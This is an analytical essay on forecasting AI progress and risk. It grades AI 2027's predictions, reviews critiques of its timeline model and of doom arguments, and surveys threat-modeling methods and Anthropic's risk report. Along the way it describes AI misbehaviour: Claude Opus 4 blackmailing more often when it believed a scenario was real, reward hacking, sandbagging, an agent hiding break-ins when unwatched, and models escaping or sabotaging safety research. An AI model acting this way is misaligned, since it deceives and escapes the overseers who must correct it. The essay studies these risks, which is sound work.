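In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the 2025 predictions of AI 2027, a scenario they had co-written, with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when they published the scenario in April 2025. In the scenario, leading AI companies reach $500 billion in June, after two months. OpenAI was worth that much in October, after six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

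| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading AI company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

Overall, they estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75% after more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of about 70% to 90%.

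At 65% of the story's pace, a step that the story reaches after 24 months would take 24/0.65, or about 37 months. The move from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes place during 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

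The 65% comes from averaging over categories of prediction, such as revenue or computing power. If every prediction counts separately, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo think those figures are less informative, so they chose the lower one as their headline.

It can also be unclear what the prediction was. One important measure is METR's 80% **time horizon**, the length of tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

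The story's descriptions of everyday AI were largely accurate. In the story, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but few people use them. OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and the agent struggled to find users. Lifland and Kokotajlo also count the rise of independent coding agents as a correct prediction, though fewer people than they expected used them through workplace chat programs.

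We can't tell how impressive this record is without knowing what other people predicted. The research group Epoch AI checked the forecasts for 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey. Their median forecast for the best SWE-bench Verified score at the end of the year was 88%, and the actual score was about 81%, so the scenario's overestimate was a common one. Respondents also expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and the AI 2027 team's forecast was closer.

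The survey also shows that a year of results can do little to settle when AGI will arrive, because people who disagree by decades about that can still agree about next year's test scores. Half the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected this later, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

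### The November 2026 update

By November the team thought one part of the story was happening ahead of schedule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, drew on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level the story doesn't reach until five months later, around April 2027.

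This can be true even though the story's other measures are behind. The 75% figure combines measures such as test scores, revenue and company valuations, while the 1.7 covers only how much AI is speeding up its own development. The story's 2027 events depend mainly on that speedup, so it matters more for the later dates than OpenAI's valuation does.

Less than three months earlier, the team's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November. So the result supports the story's timing but counts against the model its authors were using. They had several ideas about where the model went wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

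They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In the story, it arrives in August 2027. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These are large changes to base mainly on one estimate of one company's progress. The team published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and it warned that the modeling might contain errors.

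In August the same people had disagreed widely about when AI would be able to replace a leading company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070.

### titotal's critique of the timeline model

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the calculations behind the story's dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). One of the team's methods extended METR's time horizons into the future until AI could do the work of the best programmers. Lifland and Nikola, another forecaster, each gave about a 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, and about 40% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

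The faster curve has a strange property. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction a less than the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − a)^n)/a months.

This never exceeds T/a, however large n gets. The team's central estimates were T = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, so the curve fits infinitely many doublings into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029 whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still in mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, however, partly because the model also included the ordinary exponential curve.

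This is a serious problem for testing, because measurements of what AI can do now can't do much to correct a forecast whose most likely date hardly depends on it. The team could still defend the curve as an approximation over a short period, as titotal accepts. But the team had allowed no uncertainty in the 10%, one of the most important numbers in the model, though it later changed this. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors and agreed with some of it, but disagreed with titotal about method.

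A first year of data that matches the faster curve doesn't confirm it either, because an ordinary exponential would look almost the same. Starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes, an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of 4.5 months reaches about 95 minutes after one year, and the faster curve reaches about 115. Real data are too noisy to separate these reliably. After three years, the ordinary exponential reaches 64 hours, while the faster curve reaches about 9,900 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work.

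titotal also rejected an argument the team had made for the faster curve. Companies used to wait longer before releasing their models, and the team thought the shrinking delay was a reason to expect the growth in time horizons to accelerate. titotal pointed out that it makes recent growth look faster than it really was, because the newer models came out sooner after their makers finished them. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

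All this is about when AI will become a superhuman programmer. If titotal is right, we should trust the dates less, but we learn little about whether such an AI would be misaligned.

### What the early predictions can support

The two endings of AI 2027 share the same story until the committee votes in October 2027. Every earlier event is equally probable under both, so even if all of them happened exactly as written, the Bayes factor would be 1 and neither ending would be favored.

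If the early predictions come true, they can still raise p(doom) by providing evidence that progress is fast. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to slow progress, a 30% chance to fast progress that people keep under control, and a 10% chance to fast progress that ends in catastrophe. Then AI research speeds up in a way that was 60% likely if progress is fast and 10% likely if it is slow. The chance of slow progress falls to 20%, the chance of controlled fast progress rises to 60%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 20%.

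The chance of catastrophe has doubled, but fast progress under control is still three times as likely as fast progress that ends in catastrophe. To change that ratio, this person would need evidence about the goals of very capable AIs, and about whether people can detect those goals and stop an AI that turns against them.

### Buterin on the missing defenses

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticized the ending without disputing that superintelligence could be dangerous. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the story while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Even in the race ending, medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029, and if technology advances that far, people should be much harder to kill with a virus.

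Buterin estimates that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of four, rapid infection tests by another factor of three, and strengthening the immune system by another factor of 1.5. Together, these measures could cut spread by a factor of 18. Without immunity or precautions, one person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others. After an 18-fold cut, each case would cause at most about one more, and an outbreak would struggle to grow. The story also requires the weapon to spread quietly, which machines that read the genetic code of unfamiliar viruses in the air could prevent.

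Buterin argues that the defenses don't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already has a lot of power might not attack if it saw a high chance that the attack would at least partly fail.

Buterin says these defenses need local security forces the leading AI doesn't run, computer systems it can't hack all at once, and people it hasn't persuaded to leave themselves undefended. He thinks AI could help with the last two, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do or warning people when another AI tries to manipulate them. But in AI 2027, OpenBrain has already put Agent-4 in charge of the company's cybersecurity. A defender of the scenario could say that people who trust an AI that much would probably let it run their other defenses too.

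So the disagreement is about who controls the defenses and how quickly people install them, and forecasters can measure both before any catastrophe. Buterin admits that the argument is speculative, but it does show that the race ending requires both a misaligned superintelligence and a world in which nobody else's technology keeps up.

### Theories that predict only the end

Readers can grade AI 2027 against events because it gives dates for so many details. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence includes no such details, and Mechanize argues that their theory is compatible with any evidence from today's AIs.

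Mechanize thinks we would see something different if the theory were right. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in the training data, and developers keep giving AIs new tools and powers. Yet people rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, developers also made AI much easier to control by releasing models, noticing problems and fixing them.

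Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason to discount this evidence. They divide history into a time before an AI is strong enough to kill us and a time after, and argue that safety methods tested in the first period must work on the first try in the second. Mechanize replies that there are many stages in between. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AIs pass through similar stages, they will have chances to resist control before they are able to take over, and people can learn from what they do.

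Mechanize's claim that the theory is unfalsifiable is in some tension with its claim that the good behavior of today's AIs is evidence against the theory. That behavior can count against the theory only if the theory predicted something different, such as that we would catch AIs plotting, and then the theory is falsifiable. Mechanize could answer that the theory did make predictions, and that Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted it when those predictions failed. That is a complaint about how the two treat evidence, and a reader would have to check it against what they wrote at the time.

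#### Endpoints and midpoints

Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, had already made this charge in the 2024 forum discussion where he criticized Yudkowsky's answer that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. He wrote that MIRI researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the disaster. Several of them seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while his own figure was below 20%. He argued that anyone with a theory good enough to justify such confidence should be able to predict something sooner with it.

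One commenter defended Yudkowsky's answer by arguing that a distant outcome can be easier to predict than a nearer one, using the collapse of the Gulf Stream as an example. If scientists expect the current to collapse before 2095, most likely around the middle of the century, they can be more than 95% sure that it will be gone in 2100 but only about 60% sure that it will still be there in 2040.

I think another commenter gave the best counterargument. A sound theory of how something will end usually lets us predict some of what happens along the way, though not everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say where telescopes will see it next month, but not what color it will be. People who predicted early in 2020 that Covid would infect millions within five months also had an idea of how many it would infect within two. Even the Gulf Stream forecast should come with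 predictions about how the current will weaken.

The same is true of Yudkowsky's own example in *Belief in Intelligence*. He contrasts a friend's drive to the airport with a coin that someone turns over every minute. The rule for the coin gives the right face at every minute up to the hundredth. No such rule gives which turns the friend will take, but a passenger can expect the car to get closer to the airport on the whole, and should worry if the friend stops for a two-hour lunch.

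A third commenter pointed out that people such as Leonardo da Vinci expected human flight centuries before anyone built an airplane, because birds showed that flight was possible. They were right that humans would fly, though they got many of the details wrong. Barnett agreed that superintelligence may be possible in the same way, but replied that this is very different from saying that doom is more than 80% likely. He has a good point, because evidence that a technology is possible doesn't show that it will lead to disaster.

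Other commenters argued that even a correct theory might not predict visible signs before the point of no return. If so, the theory may still be true, but the lack of signs can't justify its supporters' strong confidence, so they need other evidence.

Kokotajlo, who published AI 2027 the following year, argued in the same discussion that it makes no sense to call a theory unfalsifiable on its own, only relative to another theory that makes the same predictions. If "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will be fine" both predict helpful chatbots, then helpful chatbots can't refute either. Another commenter objected that some theories rule out more than others. For example, "the sky is green" rules out a blue sky, while "the sky is green or not green" rules out nothing.

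Kokotajlo's definition applies to optimists too. Someone who says AI will be safe because developers will fix each problem as it appears should say what they would expect to see if that were false.

#### When "unfalsifiable" doesn't imply false

The AI researcher Vojta Kovarik asked other forum users when it is a mistake to conclude that an unfalsifiable claim is false. One of them distinguished claims that nobody could test even in principle, which are in a sense empty, from claims that are merely hard to test in practice, such as "A superintelligence would kill us". The commenter was also unsurprised that some warnings about AI come with few early predictions, because they concern dangers that would be hard to see coming.

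Kovarik agreed, but thought it would be better to ask when unfalsifiability is evidence against a claim. He thought it often is, because conspiracy theorists and people who want to fool themselves tend to make claims that nobody can check. But he also thought many scientists take this too far and stop paying attention to a claim as soon as they hear that it can't be tested.

Both of them were suspicious of predictions that are hard to test but held with great confidence. That suspicion applies more to Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of disaster, than to someone who gives it a 10% chance. It also applies to anyone nearly certain that a superintelligence would be safe.

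By the rules of probability, a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a theory and sees a 50% chance that a warning sign will appear this year. If the sign would raise their confidence to 70%, its absence must lower it to 30%. People who say that every blackmailing chatbot supports their theory should therefore become at least slightly less confident when chatbots behave well, though the drop can be small if good behavior was likely anyway.

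### Warning signs to agree on in advance

The following signs could be useful to people who want to agree in advance on what would change their minds, because at least one serious theory of AI makes each of them more likely than its rivals do:

- AI research speeds up because AIs are doing more of it.
- AIs that do this research stop reasoning in text that people can read.
- AIs behave worse when they think nobody is checking.
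- AIs deliberately do worse than they could on tests or on safety research.
- The means of attack, such as help with biological weapons, improve faster than the defenses against them.

The evidence for the first sign has become much stronger. METR ran experiments in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), early 2025 models slowed the programmers down, but newer ones sped them up. METR also says this method has become unreliable, because some programmers refused to take part or left out tasks that they expected AI to speed up. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than measured. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress than a straight-line trend since 2023 on three of four measures of what AI can do. The cause seems to be models that reason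 at length before answering, so this isn't direct evidence that AI is doing the research. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is more direct evidence.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write in *AI 2027* that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and their story should be more optimistic. They put the loss of readable reasoning in early 2027. In mid-2025, people could still learn something from a leading model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

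This result is mixed for both sides. Reward hacking, or cheating to score well, is one of the future risks Mechanize considers most plausible, so it doesn't count against Mechanize's view. METR didn't find deliberate underperformance, which would have been much harder for Mechanize to explain.

There is stronger evidence that AIs behave differently when they think someone is testing them. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail far more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test. This makes good test results less reassuring, but it doesn't show that the model has a hidden long-term plan.

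A fall in the rate of bad behavior hardly favors either AI 2027's theory or Mechanize's, because both predict it. In AI 2027, Agent-3 lies less as its training continues, and OpenBrain can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Researchers would learn more from a test like the one that exposes Agent-4. If adding noise to a model makes it better at safety research, the model may have been holding back, because an honest model has no obvious reason to improve.

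In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecast was a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high in 2025. OpenAI raised it. The forecasters had underestimated how much AI could help people without expert training. This makes misuse more worrying, and it also matters for the risk from a misaligned AI, which might seek the same weapons. To test Buterin's argument, somebody would need to track air filters, virus detection and secure software in the same way.

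### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A prediction of disaster can turn out false because people acted on it. If scientists predict a disastrous flood and the government builds a dike in time, the flood won't happen as predicted, though the scientists were right about the danger. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that this happens especially with disasters, because many of the people who could prevent them are listening to the predictions.

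A forecast of catastrophe can change the risk it describes, which makes it hard to state a single accurate probability. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 50% if everyone ignores it and 10% if everyone takes it as seriously as possible, and that it falls steadily as the forecast p rises, so that the true risk is 0.5 − 0.4p. If a trusted forecaster announces 50%, people respond and the risk falls to 30%, so the forecast was too high. A forecast of 10% would be too low, because people would relax and the risk would be 46%.

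A reader of the essay pointed out that there is usually a forecast that remains correct after people have heard it. There must be at least one if the risk changes smoothly with the forecast. Here it is about 36%, because 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.36 ≈ 0.36. But people don't always respond smoothly. Suppose a government ignores forecasts below 30%, which leaves the risk at 40%, and passes strict laws at 30% or above, which cuts the risk to 5%. Then no forecast can be right, because any forecast below 30% is too low and any forecast of 30% or more is too high.

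Unfolding Atlas recommends conditional predictions instead. The forecaster can say that the risk is 40% without the laws and 5% with them, and both figures can be accurate whatever the government does. The government can also use them to see how much its decision matters. Some of the disagreement about p(doom) may come from people silently assuming different responses. Stefan Schubert uses the term **sleepwalk bias** for the tendency to underestimate how society will respond to a danger.

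AI 2027 has something of this form, since its two endings follow from different decisions by a committee about the same AI. It also depicts growing public concern, with 20% of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027. At the end of 2025, the real figure for computers and advancing technology was about 0.6%, and the survey's forecasters had expected 2%. Pressure to slow down may come later than AI 2027 assumes if concern rises much more slowly than in the story, while a faster rise may mean that the committee never faces its decision.

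Lifland and colleagues also made their November forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in the same post they called for companies to pause. If companies pause and automated researchers don't arrive in 2027, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. To deserve credit for preventing a catastrophe, the forecasters would have to show that the pause took place, that warnings like theirs helped bring it about, and that the systems the companies would otherwise have built were dangerous. Researchers could study the last question by testing the strongest models that companies had built before they paused.

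## Building threat models that show their uncertainty

Governments and AI companies have to prepare for disasters that nobody has seen and whose probability forecasters dispute. They need scenarios with enough detail to plan around, but they don't have to treat any one of them as the forecast. A threat model that shows its uncertainty has five parts:

- a list of hazards, meaning things that could start a disaster
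- a chain of events leading from each hazard to the harm
- the conditions each chain depends on, with warning signs that those conditions are present
- a probability or a range for each step where there is evidence for one, and a blank where there isn't
- a statement of what the list may miss

Suppose a company runs AI agents that test its own computer security. One hazard is that an agent breaks into another organization's computers and nobody stops it before it does serious damage. The agent would need internet access to do this, and a warning sign would be an agent trying passwords on systems outside its task. The company may have records of how often its monitoring misses things, but it probably has none of how often an agent would do damage on purpose. Its list of hazards also leaves out thieves who steal the agent and use it themselves.

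Critics can then dispute each part separately. Someone might accept the chain but reject the probabilities, or accept both but point out a missing hazard.

### A small event tree

An **event tree** starts from one event and branches forward wherever things could go more than one way. A **fault tree** starts from the final harm and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale use of both was in a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear reactors.

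Here is an event tree for the agent that breaks into another organization's computers, with invented numbers.

| Does the company notice in time? | Does anyone prevent serious damage? | Probability of this path |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (60%) | Yes (90%) | 54% |
| Yes (60%) | No (10%) | 6% |
| No (40%) | Yes, the other organization does (50%) | 20% |
| No (40%) | No (50%) | 20% |

The two paths that end in serious damage add up to 26%. If there is a 10% chance of such a break-in each year, the yearly risk of serious damage is 2.6%.

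The company may not know how often it would notice a break-in. If the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, the chance that a break-in leads to serious damage ranges from 38% down to 14%, and the company should report that range. It can still use the tree to compare improvements. Raising the chance of noticing from 60% to 90% would cut the chance of serious damage from 26% to 14%, while a perfect response to every break-in the company notices would cut it only to 20%.

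Some disagreements are about which branches a tree should have, and a range can't show them. A critic might think that a capable agent would wait until nobody was watching, so the company would notice only 10% of its break-ins and serious damage would follow 46% of the time. The critic's tree has an earlier branch for whether the agent waits, and records of careless agents won't show who is right. Averaging the two trees' estimates to get 36% would hide the dispute, so it's better to publish both trees.

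### What AI risk models lack

Jackson and colleagues' paper, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop with 22 experts. It covers catastrophic misuse of AI, mainly for cyberattacks and weapons, and some ways people could lose control of AI. Researchers have become better at writing scenarios, but they have few methods for giving them probabilities or comparing their importance. They also disagree about which events lead to which, and usually show this only indirectly, by presenting several scenarios.

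The numbers for a tree can come from tests, past incidents or experts, and the workshop found problems with each. A test can show that an AI can do something dangerous, but not how often anyone would use it that way. Incident records often don't show how much AI contributed. Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some researchers have used language models to simulate experts, which is cheaper, but it means AI systems are helping to estimate the risk from systems like themselves.

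More detail can make a model worse because it adds more possible correlations. Five uncertain quantities form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities form 45. Most models leave these correlations out, even though an AI that writes good malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Leaving them out can make the overall estimate badly wrong. Most models also describe a single attack against fixed defenses, while real attackers and defenders respond to each other.

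Many participants expected the field to need several models instead of one. Weather forecasters can average their models and give more weight to those with better track records, but no model of AI catastrophe has a track record. Several models can still help with decisions. For example, the company's tree gives a 26% chance of serious damage and the critic's gives 46%, but under both, the company would gain more by detecting more break-ins than by responding better to the ones it already detects.

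Researchers can still check single branches of these models, for example by measuring how much an AI helps novice hackers and comparing the result with the model's estimate. Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording every assumption and the evidence for it. Modelers can then revise an estimate as soon as an assumption fails, for instance when a company releases a much stronger AI.

### Which warning signs to watch

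A threat model could list hundreds of warning signs, but some deserve much more attention than others. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the most informative ones. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would greatly change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimates.

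A sign is most useful if it would shift people's estimates a lot and has a reasonable chance of appearing. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1%. One sign would raise the estimate to 20% but has only a 0.1% chance of appearing. Another would raise it only to 3% but has a 30% chance. The forecaster will probably learn more by watching for the second.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. The exact scores don't mean much, because they come from only eight forecasters making quick judgments about very small probabilities. Still, a question's popularity seems to be a poor guide to whether its answer would change people's minds.

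The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Such an event would be strong evidence, but it would come only after many people had died. The question of whether a developer will have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable a power-seeking AI also scored well, and it is more useful for planners.

### Dark speculation

Even a perfect method for assigning probabilities would be useless for a disaster nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. It proposes a procedure for imagining more of the third group before they happen.

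A precedent comes from terrorism insurance. In a 2024 request for data, a US government program asked insurers to estimate their losses from an attack that had never happened, a car bomb in Atlanta. The request gave the street corner, the time (11 a.m. on September 19, 2023), the weight of the explosive, the amount of radioactive cesium in the car and the direction of the wind.

The scenario's date had already passed when insurers received the request, so nobody could have mistaken it for a forecast. It was detailed because an insurer can't estimate its losses without knowing which buildings the cesium would reach. This is a good answer to the complaint that naming a date and a place means claiming to know the future.

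Carpenter and colleagues would do something similar for AI, in six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the story is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into one figure for the risk.
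5. It publishes the story and the new figure.
6. It writes another story, and the process repeats.

The best stories include a point where somebody could have prevented the disaster, because planners can then look for ways to make that intervention happen. The writers and the underwriters work separately so that the underwriters read even a frightening story skeptically. Separating them may not be enough, since the professional forecasters in Istanbul overrated a story about Poland that they hadn't written. The agency could check for overrating by asking a second group of underwriters how likely the outcome is, without showing them the story.

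#### The formal model

In the model, each kind of catastrophe occurs at random, on average λ times a year, and causes an average loss of ξ. The expected yearly loss from that kind is λ × ξ, and the knowable risk is the sum of these losses over every kind that people have observed or imagined. Catastrophes nobody has imagined add an unknown amount of risk.

Suppose one kind of AI accident has happened about once every ten years and costs $2 billion ($200 million a year). The agency then writes two stories. The underwriters expect the first to happen once in 100 years and cost $50 billion ($500 million a year), and the second to happen once in 1,000 years and cost $200 billion ($200 million a year). Together, the three bring the knowable risk to $900 million a year.

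An analyst who doesn't speculate systematically will still think of some imagined catastrophes. If π is the share of that risk they take into account, their estimate falls short by

(1 − π) × (the expected yearly loss from imagined catastrophes).

If π is 20%, the shortfall is 0.8 × $700 million, or $560 million, and the analyst's estimate is only $340 million.

This makes speculation look clearly better, but the result depends on the model's assumption that the underwriters' errors average out. If they judged both stories to be three times as likely as they were, the agency would overestimate the risk by $1.4 billion, a much bigger error than the analyst's. Carpenter and colleagues discuss this danger and think that experienced underwriters would correct overanxious stories, but nobody has tested this for AI.

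The insurance precedent also covers only part of the procedure. The Atlanta request was for estimates of insurers' losses, not the likelihood of the attack, and likelihood is the harder of the two to estimate for AI. A dollar figure makes little sense for human extinction, so the method seems best suited to disasters that are large but leave most people alive.

Two further problems would remain even with excellent underwriters. Catastrophes may not be independent, since one successful attack can show others how to attack. And after many rounds of speculation, the agency might become too confident that it has thought of everything.

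### Planning for many scenarios

Governments often rank threats by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Influenza was the top risk on Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms, a defining feature of Covid. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use this example to support a different method, which is to ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises, without first deciding which is most likely.

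They considered four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight possible combinations. For cyberattacks, the features were whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. If several scenarios fit one combination, they chose the most severe.

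This is meant to keep planners from choosing only the threats they already have in mind. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the US government once used for national planning involved terrorism, so the resulting list of capabilities was skewed toward it too.

Mengesha and colleagues then coded each government capability against each scenario. They recorded whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. Each pairing of a capability with a scenario thus becomes a row of short answers that planners can compare with other rows.

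Scenarios within one class differed about as much as scenarios from different classes, for example in how many irreplaceable capabilities they required. If this finding is right, a government that correctly predicts a cyberattack still wouldn't know what to prepare. If it planned for the most likely kind of cyberattack and a different kind occurred, the response needed could differ from the plan as much as the response to a biological attack would.

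I would treat this as a reason to check plans against several scenarios, not as a measurement of how much real crises vary. Mengesha and colleagues chose the scenarios in each class to be as different as possible, which would increase the variation within classes. They had also rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, no more than twice each, and they call the results tentative.

The pilot also compared several rules a government might use to choose which capabilities to build. Under most of them, getting institutions ready to act and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top. But a capability can be useful in nearly every crisis without being enough to end any of them. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, institutional readiness qualified in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for the ability to contain an AI already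 in use.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

A **robust** choice is one that does acceptably well in every scenario on the list, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Suppose a government can afford only one of three measures. The table gives invented figures for how much of the harm each measure would prevent in each scenario.

| Measure | AI-designed pandemic | Attack on the power grid | AI spreading across rented servers |
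|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine factory | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Backup power | 0% | 70% | 10% |
| Staffed crisis center | 45% | 40% | 40% |

If the government wants to prevent at least 30% of the harm whatever happens, it should choose the crisis center. Ministers can agree on this even if they completely disagree about which scenario is most likely.

The crisis center also prevents the largest share of the harm on average, unless the pandemic or the grid attack is more than 50% likely to be the one that happens. (For the vaccine factory to do better, the pandemic's probability must be above about 53%.) A minister who is 70% sure it will be a pandemic has a good reason to prefer the factory, and the others only need to decide whether they believe that estimate.

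Now suppose an adviser adds a fourth scenario, in which an AI first disables every communications network in the country. The crisis center would prevent none of the harm in that scenario. A system of paper instructions and couriers would prevent 30% of the harm in each of the four scenarios. That system is now the only measure that passes the government's test, so the rule requires the government to buy it.

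But this is a bad choice if the fourth scenario has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. The crisis center prevents at least 40% of the harm in the other three, so it does better on average unless the fourth scenario is at least 25% likely. To choose the crisis center, the government only needs to be confident that the fourth scenario's probability is well below 25%.

Carpenter and colleagues warn against a regulator imposing the strictest possible rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world. Leaving a scenario off the list is also a judgment about probability, even if nobody writes down a number. Averaging across scenarios involves the same kind of unstated judgment. Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, so adding five similar cyberattacks to the list would make defenses against cyberattacks look more valuable.

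The table is also limited because it treats the scenarios as equally harmful. Preventing 40% of the deaths in a blackout is very different from having a 40% chance of preventing extinction. If one scenario could kill everyone, a government might reasonably adopt a measure against it even if that measure would be useless in the others.

### Anthropic's published threat model

AI companies now publish their own threat models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The 186-page report also covers risks from automated AI research and from chemical and biological weapons.

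The section on misalignment describes eight pathways to catastrophe. An earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, also used eight, which METR (2026) lists in a review. A model could work slightly below its ability across a lot of safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It could hide flaws in code or tamper with training data to help future misaligned models. It could escape and operate on its own, or keep running secretly inside the company. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers, or influence decisions in major governments.

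The August report doesn't depend only on blocking these pathways one at a time. Much of its argument consists of general claims, including these:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- Severe misalignment that runs through a model's behavior and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely".
- If such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

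Anthropic is much more confident that its models have no hidden, pervasive misalignment than it is in its safeguards against it. So the case depends heavily on the evidence that there is none, which comes from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the current models were trained, and tests of how they behave. Anthropic thinks hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" given any one of these, and "very unlikely" given all of them.

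That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are fairly independent. Suppose someone starts at even odds of hidden misalignment, and each kind of evidence divides those odds by three. Together they reduce the odds to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%. But if a shared flaw makes all four worth only as much as one, the probability is 25%. One such flaw could be that the model recognizes tests and behaves well in them, since earlier models might have fooled their testers in the same way.

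Anthropic lists four limitations. Its models may recognize tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than it believes. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. Some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

Anthropic also raised its overall assessment of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. A threat model that changes when something goes wrong is more informative than one that never changes, though "low" doesn't specify a number.

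Outside review can help readers decide how far to trust such a document. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could examine the argument more thoroughly than the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but redacted nothing.

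### The missing pathway

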